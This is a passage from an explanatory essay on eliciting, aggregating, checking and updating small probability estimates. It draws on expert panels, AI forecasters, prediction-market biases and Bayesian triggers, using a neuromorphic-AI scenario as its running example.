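The private estimates, discussion and second round come from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied a version of it to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated ten factors, including the number of attackers and the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, for AI systems at five levels of ability. Each expert therefore gave 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion, and the experts then estimated everything again. The researchers write that such a process takes weeks or months.

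Some answers still looked like mistakes. One expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a number three times lower, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels of one factor. The ranges were also hard to compare. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the rest of the group's, as one would expect, but for others the two were almost unrelated. One expert's "1 to 3 percent" may therefore express much more doubt than another's.

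Discussion may not produce agreement either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, didn't materially change either side's views in the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than half, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. More experts than superforecasters had dropped out by then.

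The institute later brought together 22 people in two groups, a concerned group that put the risk at 25 percent and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1 percent. Each person spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, but the gap hardly changed. Learning the answer to even the most useful question that would be settled by 2030 could be expected to close only about one percentage point of it. In the original tournament, Karger saw people change their minds when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked, but rarely when someone cited a philosopher's estimate. A panel on neuromorphic AI should therefore use discussion to find missing facts and misread definitions, and accept any disagreement that remains.

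Motivation is another problem, because a prize that depends on what happens in 2070 gives people little reason to work harder today. An organizer can instead pay people for predicting what skilled forecasters will say. Rodriguez and Harris discuss an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon have known answers. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. The organizer should still ask for each person's own probability separately, to avoid the confusion that arose in the institute's later panel on AI progress.

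### Combining the answers

Suppose five panelists give the neuromorphic scenario 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 20 percent. The three usual ways of combining these answers give different results. The median is 1 percent, and the arithmetic mean is 4.9 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.3 percent. To calculate it, the organizer converts each answer to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

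The next table changes one answer at a time.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 20% becomes 40% | 20% becomes 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.9% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 1.5% |

The median is useful because it changes little if one person misunderstands the question or types 20 instead of 2. But it also changes little if one person gives a different estimate because only they know about an important result.

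The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and treats a disagreement by a factor of ten the same way in either direction. It also gives the same result whether the panelists update by Bayes' rule before or after the organizer combines their answers, because if new evidence triples everyone's odds, their geometric mean triples too. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 11.2 percent if they update before and 13.4 percent if they update after.

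This rule handles very low answers poorly. A single zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which applies the rule to answers from the 2022 tournament, leaves the zeros out. But if the panelist at 0.1 percent here says zero instead and the organizer drops the answer, the result rises from 1.3 to 2.4 percent, even though the panelist's estimate fell. It is better to ask that panelist for the smallest number they would bet on.

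The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one panelist has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. Averaging complete tables row by row also gives rows that still add up to 100 percent, while medians and geometric means usually don't. The mean also keeps a minority's warning visible, which matters when the harm would be large. But one panelist accounts for four-fifths of the 4.9 percent.

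Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, objects to combining single-number forecasts at all. Experts make extreme errors on these forecasts so often that the average may never converge, and adding experts can make it worse. Cooke recommends combining whole probability distributions, preferably with more weight for experts who have done well before. The objection applies directly to quantities such as the cost of training a spiking network in 2035. It applies less to the five answers above, because a probability for a yes-or-no event already describes the whole distribution and can't exceed 100 percent.

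The order of calculation also matters when panelists estimate a chain of steps. Suppose one panelist gives each of two steps 90 percent and another gives each 10 percent. Multiplying each panelist's own estimates gives 81 percent and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. If the organizer averages the estimates for each step first and then multiplies, the result is 25 percent. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by picking one expert at random for each run of their simulation and using all of that expert's estimates.

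For a panel whose members have read the same material, the geometric mean of odds seems the best headline number, with the arithmetic mean reported beside it for planners who care most about the harm. But checking that the panelists are answering the same question is probably a better use of the organizer's time than choosing a rule. The last column of the table shows the results if the panelist at 20 percent had been counting hybrid systems and changes the answer to 3 percent. The three rules then give between 0.9 and 1.5 percent, so the choice between them hardly matters.

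### What AI forecasters add

AI systems have recently begun to forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested language models on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, whose answers could not have been in the training data, and found that expert forecasters beat the best model. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

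Much less is known about how well AI systems handle probabilities of 1 or 2 percent. Tournament questions have to resolve soon, and a forecaster can do well on many of them by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change beat individual forecasters, partly because many of the unlikely events didn't happen.

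The methods that make bots successful can also distort their smallest probabilities. Many bot makers set a floor and a ceiling for their forecasts, because misreading one question and forecasting it with extreme confidence can erase a season's gains in score. In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, 38 percent of the winners who answered a survey set such limits, and doing so was correlated with higher scores among the winners. But a bot with a floor of 2 percent will give the same 2 percent forecast for a neuromorphic breakthrough and for something a thousand times less likely.

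Some developers also correct a bot's forecasts using its past results. One common method multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. If the constant is 1.3, a forecast of 40 percent becomes 37 percent, but a forecast of 2 percent becomes 0.6 percent. A correction fitted mostly to forecasts in the middle of the scale can thus change a small probability threefold without any evidence that small probabilities need that change.

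Murray and colleagues compared AI and human estimates. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds for one round, because a second hadn't significantly changed the quality of the estimates. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The model sometimes also estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which made no sense under the instructions. The close match on probabilities is encouraging for ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that either group was right. The study also didn't test rare events like the neuromorphic scenario.

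The five simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human ones did. Five personas of one model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so an organizer shouldn't count them as five independent judgments, even though they may have had good reasons to agree. In the neuromorphic case, the wiki's 1–3 percent may itself be Claude's guess, so the same range from another Claude model would be weak confirmation, especially if that model found the wiki through a web search.

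AI systems are probably more useful for testing the question. An organizer can't ask nine busy experts the same thing in twenty ways, and the experts would remember their earlier answers. Each fresh copy of a model answers without seeing the earlier answers, so the organizer can ask some copies for a percentage and others for "1 in X", show the drivers to only half of them, and swap the neuromorphic scenario for optical chips to see whether the answer changes. If a model gives 2 percent in one format and 1 in 5,000 in the other, averaging won't help, because the model has no stable estimate.

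## Checking the number against track records and errors of reasoning

A panel can agree on 2 percent in every answer format and still be wrong. One way to check is to look at how often events given very low probabilities have happened. On one open forecasting platform, such events happened many times as often as forecast, but on one betting market they happened less than half as often as their prices implied.

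### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates above, also had questions with short deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Four of these were about how well AI would do on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

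| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. That alone proves little, since about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen. Together, the four results would favor the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about 65 if they were independent. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

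Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Both mistakes suggest a lower probability for the neuromorphic scenario. Neuromorphic hardware needs factories and customers, as carbon capture does, and it has to beat the kind of AI whose progress the forecasters underestimated. In the simple race formula, raising the incumbent's rate from 20 to 30 percent a year lowers the neuromorphic chance from 2.0 to 1.3 percent. A few questions from one tournament aren't enough to justify that change, but they are a reason to doubt anyone who cites the Olympiad result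 to argue for raising every small probability about AI.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the quantities change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule is no use for the neuromorphic question, because it gives every breakthrough a probability of zero. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so we can't simply trust whoever scored best.

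One tournament question that can still test the two groups' forecasts is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. A "yes" would favor the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

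### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets have far more data, but their prices are an unreliable guide to the probability of unlikely events. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 3 cents as a probability of 3 percent. However, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more money on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias that researchers first documented at racetracks.

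*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 46,282 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money. Fees explain only a small part of this loss. They were at most about 7 percent of a cheap contract's price, and only traders who accepted an existing offer paid them. If the percentage loss were the same at every price up to 10 cents, events priced at 2 cents would have happened less than 1 percent of the time.

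This may happen because people overestimate small probabilities or because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. Disagreement also matters, since the people who buy a long shot are those who rate its chances highest. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern by assuming modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

The bias appears to differ between exchanges. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket, a larger market. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 percent of the money spent, with an uncertainty range from a 47 percent loss to an 8 percent gain. Weighting every yes-or-no question equally reduced the loss to 6.3 percent. Grouping related questions, such as those about each candidate in one election, and weighting each group equally produced a 4.1 percent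 gain.

| Subject on Polymarket | Return below 10 cents, each question equal | Return below 10 cents, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | −21% | −19% |
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Culture | −26% | −19% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Technology is the closest subject to the neuromorphic scenario. A loss of about 20 percent would turn a price of 2 cents into a probability of 1.6 percent, which is well within the published range. (The dollar-weighted figure for technology is also compatible with no loss at all.)

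The change from a loss to a gain came almost entirely from groups with many questions, where long shots tended to do worse. A list of ten possible routes to transformative AI resembles such a group, so its author should worry about having set each probability too high. However, returns didn't fall steadily as the number of questions in a group rose.

Cheap contracts can also have a negative average return even when their prices, on average, understate the probability of winning. When every Polymarket question counted equally, cheap contracts lost money on average but paid off 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and never wins, while another costs 8 cents and wins 10 percent of the time. Their returns are −100 and +25 percent, an average loss of 37.5 percent. But the first wins 1 point less often than its price implies and the second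 2 points more often, so on average they win half a point more often. Someone who wants to correct a forecast needs these errors in probability, which reports of lost money don't provide.

### Short horizons and long ones

Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days before a market closed. The most common kind of market in their data was open for only 24 hours, while the neuromorphic question may stay open for decades.

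The bias seems to be worse when the outcome is further away. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and time horizon, Le estimated a slope, the number by which a price's log odds must be multiplied to match how often the events happened. A slope of 1 means the prices need no correction, and a slope above 1 means long shots cost too much. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

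The subjects differ even more, with slopes of 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment more than a month ahead. Based on the slope alone, a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of about 0.6 percent in politics and 5.6 percent in entertainment. Le excluded prices below 5 cents, so applying these slopes to a price of 2 cents would be an extrapolation. The bias can also change within two days. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that long shots in daily temperature markets were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours ahead, and slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before the day's peak.

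In a market on the neuromorphic scenario, traders would also have little reason to correct a price that is too high. If the contract costs 2 cents, a trader who thinks it is overpriced can buy the opposite side for 98 cents and, if right, receive $1 when the question is settled. If that takes ten years, the profit is about 0.2 percent a year, which is less than almost any savings account pays.

### Forecasting platforms

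Forecasting platforms don't require anyone to tie up money, and some of their records show the opposite error, with low forecasts that are too low. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, which anyone can join, on 108 questions about politics, economics and COVID-19. The open platform's lowest forecasts averaged 0.4 percent, but the events happened 6.5 percent of the time. The superforecasters' forecasts didn't show this pattern, and over the whole scale they were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the open platform.

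Karvetski wrote the paper for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Even if the figure is accurate, an average error of 1.4 points is reassuring for a forecast of 40 percent but not for one of 2 percent. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that precise numbers help most when probabilities are very small, and an average over the whole scale doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in that range.

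Metaculus has a mixed record at low probabilities. Its *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*, which covered the first 48 questions to resolve, found that the better forecasters were well calibrated at low probabilities. It suggested that this was because an unlikely event usually has only a few ways to happen, whereas a likely event can fail in many ways, some of which forecasters overlook. But a user's analysis of 71 questions, posted in reply to *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, found that individual predictions of 1 percent were clearly too low. The median of everyone's final predictions didn't show this problem, perhaps because one careless prediction of 1 percent barely affects a median.

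According to Morris, people mostly treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance at all, but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. A person who clicks quickly through a list of questions may therefore set a probability too low, while an expert who has spent a month on neuromorphic chips may set one too high.

There is less data on AI forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which used data from March 2023, gives an average Brier score of 0.230 for 33 resolved AI questions, compared with 0.151 for all subjects. The AI score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that would come from always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions. However, *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* simulated the outcomes of 64 AI questions on the assumption that every forecast was perfectly calibrated, and the score was still worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the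 time. There were therefore too few questions to show that the forecasts were badly calibrated. There is almost no data on long-range forecasts. In the 2023 data, only eight Metaculus questions could be scored five years before they resolved.

### How many forecasts a small probability needs

Suppose someone wants to find out whether a forecaster's "1 percent" events really happen 1 percent of the time or 3 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting 1 percent when it is true, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing if the true rate is 3 percent. The usual approximation for the number of independent forecasts is

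> *n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The formula gives 236 forecasts. An exact calculation, which accounts for events coming in whole numbers, gives about 260. With 260 forecasts, the expected number of events is 2.6 if the true rate is 1 percent and 7.8 if it is 3 percent. The test would reject the 1 percent rate if six or more events happened.

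After *n* cases without an event, the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent level is about 3/*n*. This is why the hundred forecasts without an event in the earlier example couldn't rule out a rate of 3 percent. Bringing the limit down to 1 percent would take 300 such cases.

These numbers are valid only if the forecasts are independent, which they rarely are. Karvetski's calibration curves use 167,622 forecasts on only 108 questions. If 3,000 forecasts of 1 percent were spread evenly over 20 questions and one of the 20 events happened, 5 percent of the forecasts would come true, and the forecasts would look five times too low. Yet even if every event had a 1 percent chance, at least one would happen 18 percent of the time. The 6.5 percent on Good Judgment Open could come partly from a few surprising events that affected thousands of forecasts at once.

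### Events that arrive early

Long deadlines can also bias track records. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 3 percent chance of happening by 2050, and a researcher checks the forecasts in 2030. Perhaps ten events have happened, and the other 990 questions are still open. If the researcher scores only the settled questions, all ten forecasts of 3 percent look far too low, although they may have been right.

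Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this effect on Metaculus. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had a deadline after the data were collected. Including them raised the frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points on average. That distortion is small in the middle of the scale, but almost as large as the whole 1–3 percent range. Leaving out all questions whose deadline hasn't passed, however they turned out, solves the problem, and Metaculus does this in its public track record. Forecasts that give a probability for each year are better still, because people can score the years that are over.

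Impatience can also distort forecasts. If an event can happen at any time before a deadline, a forecaster who gave it a high probability gets credit soon if it happens early, but one who gave it a low probability may wait decades for credit. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, calculated how this affects a forecaster's best answer. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 2 percent chance, all of it early, and values an early reward twice as much as one at the deadline. Under the Brier score, they do best by reporting 3.9 percent. The paper also reports strong evidence from tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive.

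The neuromorphic question resolves when transformative AI arrives by any route. That would probably happen later if the neuromorphic route won than if the incumbent did, because the factories take time to build, so forecasters impatient for their rewards might give too low a probability. A panel's organizer can avoid this problem by not tying rewards to the final outcome.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

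Track records concern forecasters. An individual estimate can also be wrong because its argument contains a mistake, and for very small probabilities this possibility can matter more than the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it this way. Let *X* be the event and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. A report estimates the probability of *X* given *A*, but what we want to know is

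> P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

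One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff who administer drugs get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model, though based on sound theory, left out a reaction of one type of lithium.

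Their main example is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One safety argument for an earlier American collider put the risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter, below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to notice. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this.

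The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it had further arguments in case the first one failed. Any tiny black holes the collider produced should evaporate. If they don't, they shouldn't be able to lose their electric charge in the way that would make them dangerous. If both claims are wrong, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind this analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that number.

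Ord and colleagues asked how safe the collider would have to be if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low number and wanted more analysis. I find this less worrying than they did, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. When the flaw in the earlier collider's argument was fixed, the limit on the risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year.

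A common objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same objection for AI and answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

### The Space Shuttle

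After the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost Shuttles on two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

The shuttle's record before the loss of *Challenger* could hardly have settled the argument. All 24 earlier flights had succeeded, but the chance of that was 79 percent even if the engineers were right. The successes therefore favored the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3, while the loss of the 25th flight favored the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that nobody had large statistical trials to rely on.

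The formula would have improved the estimate without any new data. A manager who allowed a 10 percent chance that the 1 in 100,000 figure was badly wrong, and used the engineers' figure in that case, would have arrived at about 1 in 1,000. This is still too low, but it is a hundred times higher than the original figure.

### What to believe if the argument fails

For probabilities of a few percent, the correction is smaller and doesn't always raise the estimate. Suppose a model gives a scenario a 0.5 percent chance, there is a 10 percent chance that the model is flawed, and the scenario is 10 percent likely if it is. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.45 percent. More than two-thirds of that comes from the second term, which depends on the forecaster's guess about how likely the scenario is if the model is flawed. The next table keeps the 10 percent chance of a flaw and changes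 that guess.

| Probability if the model is flawed | Model gives 0.5% | Model gives 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.85% |
| 2% | 0.65% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.45% | 6.8% |

The 50 percent in the bottom row is too high. It feels right when one knows nothing, but even if the neuromorphic argument fails, we still know that many other routes exist and that one of them is far ahead. Using 50 percent this way for ten unlikely routes at 0.5 percent each would raise their combined probability from 5 percent to 54.5 percent, and with enough routes the total would exceed 100 percent.

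Even 10 percent per route is too high if the list is long. Suppose the same flaw, perhaps a mistake about how fast the incumbent is improving, would undermine the estimates for all ten routes. If each then gets 10 percent, nothing is left for the incumbent. It is better to redo the whole table assuming the flaw exists, for example with 60 percent for the incumbent, 10 percent for routes that nobody has thought of, and 3 percent for each of the ten named routes. If the chance of the flaw is 10 percent, a route that the model puts at 0.5 percent then ends up at 0.75 percent.

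For a single scenario, a good fallback is the probability the forecaster would have given before making the detailed argument. For the neuromorphic case, past takeovers in computing suggested between 1.2 and 3.1 percent, depending on the number of challengers. Those figures are for a takeover within ten years, which is not quite the same event, but they don't depend on guesses about training spiking networks or paying for factories. The forecaster should also consider how each possible flaw would change the probability. It falls if the factories take much longer to build than expected, and rises if the panel that judges the outcome mistakenly counts hybrid systems.

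Correcting for a flaw that the model already allows for counts it twice. The race, for instance, already included a 20 percent chance that the incumbent has stalled, so it needs no further correction for that possibility. The race and the chain of steps also give less protection against error than two independent arguments would. If each had a 10 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws were unrelated, there would be only a 1 percent chance that both were flawed. But the same forecaster chose the numbers for both, with similar beliefs about the incumbent, so the chance that both are flawed is probably much closer to 10 percent.

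The arguments for the neuromorphic estimate are rougher than those in a physics paper, and a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw seems more realistic than 10 percent. With that chance, the estimate becomes 1.8 percent if the fallback figure is 1.2 percent, and 2.3 percent if it is 3.1 percent. Both results are close to 2 percent, so the estimate in the running case stays at 2 percent.

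## Revising the estimate when evidence arrives

The 2 percent estimate has to change as news arrives about chips, training methods and the incumbent approach. One page of the Longterm Wiki recommends revising its figures by adding or subtracting percentage points. If transformers keep scaling, for example, readers should subtract 3 to 5 points from novel approaches. But the wiki gives neuromorphic hardware only 1 to 3 percent, so the revised figure would be between −4 percent and zero.

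Lowering a small probability by a fixed number of percentage points can produce zero or a negative number. Zero is nearly as bad as a negative result, because continued scaling wouldn't make a neuromorphic route impossible. Fixed steps also don't account for how much stronger the evidence must be to justify a change of a few points near zero than near 50 percent.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a scenario S after some evidence E:

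> P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / P(E)

The same rule holds for "not S". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

> odds after = odds before × P(E given S) / P(E given not S).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the scenario is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the revised odds. A probability of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49. A likelihood ratio of 5 changes the odds to 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5/(5 + 49), or 9.3 percent.

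| Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 2% |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.2% |
| 1/2 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 49 | 50% |

Multiplying the probability by the likelihood ratio, instead of multiplying the odds, is a reasonable shortcut while the result stays small. Starting from 2 percent, a ratio of 10 gives 20 percent instead of the correct 17, and a ratio of 100 gives an impossible 200 percent. Evidence against a route can keep shrinking the odds without ever reducing them to zero. Ten separate pieces of evidence that each halve the odds would take the estimate from 2 percent to about 0.002 percent.

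For a table with several rows, the forecaster multiplies each row's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that row were true, then rescales the rows to total 100 percent. In the wiki's example, which uses illustrative numbers, the evidence is that transformers keep improving with scale for two more years.

| Route to transformative AI | Before | Probability of the evidence | Product | After |
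|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent approach | 88% | 90% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Other new approaches | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| Neuromorphic hardware | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The new approaches lose about three-tenths of their probability, and the incumbent gains what they lose.

### A trigger written in full

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that would change the estimate by a stated amount. "Progress in spiking networks" is too vague, because some progress is certain. This version is specific enough to use:

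> By the end of 2030, a research group trains a spiking language model from scratch that predicts new text at least as well as a conventional transformer trained on the same data at the same cost. Each training run costs at least $1 million at market prices for hardware and electricity. A second group confirms the result.

"From scratch" rules out converted models, and the minimum cost rules out small experiments. The comparison uses cost instead of the number of operations because very efficient chips could make up for an inefficient training method. The trigger needs a deadline because otherwise nobody could ever say that it had failed to occur.

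Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the neuromorphic scenario is coming and a 6 percent chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Imagine 10,000 possible futures.

| | Trigger occurs | Trigger doesn't occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario is coming | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Scenario isn't coming | 588 | 9,212 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **708** | **9,292** | **10,000** |
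| **Estimate** | **17%** | **0.86%** | **2%** |

If the trigger occurs, the estimate rises to 120/708, or 17 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 80/9,292, or 0.86 percent. The trigger has a 7.1 percent chance of occurring, so the average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, equals the original 2 percent.

Even after this success, the scenario would probably not happen. In 588 of the 708 futures with the trigger, researchers solve the training problem but another route gets there first. Those futures deserve the most thought, because the 6 percent affects the revised estimate more than the 60 percent. Doubling the 6 percent to 12 lowers the estimate from 17 to 9.3 percent, and halving it to 3 raises the estimate to 29 percent. Raising the 60 percent to 80 only increases the estimate to 21 percent.

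The numbers should also fit the chain of steps, where affordable training of spiking networks had a 20 percent chance of happening at some point and the scenario had a 9.5 percent chance if it did. The trigger is an early and demanding version of that step, so it can justify a probability above 9.5 percent. But if the trigger accounts for 7.1 of the 20 percentage points and the scenario follows it 17 percent of the time, the scenario can follow in only about 5 percent of the cases that make up the other 12.9 points. This seems reasonable, since a method that arrives after 2030 has less time to beat the incumbent.

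### Checking triggers against today's estimate

The chance of an electricity shortage limited how far a shortage could raise the estimate. Triggers have the same limit, because the futures with both the trigger and the scenario can't outnumber all the futures with the scenario:

> P(trigger) ≤ P(scenario) / P(scenario given trigger).

A forecaster who gives a route a 2 percent probability, and would raise it to 20 percent if some event happened, can consistently give that event at most a 10 percent chance. If they think the event has a 30 percent chance, either their current estimate should be at least 6 percent or they would not really raise it to 20 percent.

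The wiki gives a 30 percent chance that energy limits become binding and a 15 percent chance that someone finds a brain-inspired algorithm. Those figures limit how much either event could raise the neuromorphic estimate.

| Driver | Its chance | Ceiling from 1% | Ceiling from 2% | Ceiling from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy limits become binding | 30% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Someone finds a brain-inspired algorithm | 15% | 6.7% | 13% | 20% |

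An estimate can reach its ceiling only if the scenario is impossible without the driver. If the scenario still has a 1 percent chance without the new algorithm, the algorithm's arrival can raise a 2 percent estimate to only 7.7 percent.

The wiki's five-row table passes the same test. It gives a 10 percent chance to an energy crisis that forces a paradigm shift. If neuromorphic hardware has a 2 percent chance of being the route to transformative AI, then, surprisingly, that chance would be at most 20 percent even after such a shift.

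Another common mistake is to list only triggers that raise the estimate. Suppose a forecaster would go to 17 percent if the spiking model appears and stay at 2 percent if it doesn't. With a 7.1 percent chance of the trigger, the expected estimate is 3.1 percent, so the forecaster should already be at 3.1 percent. The estimate then has to fall, at least slightly, if a trigger that would have raised it doesn't occur.

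### How much movement to expect

Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

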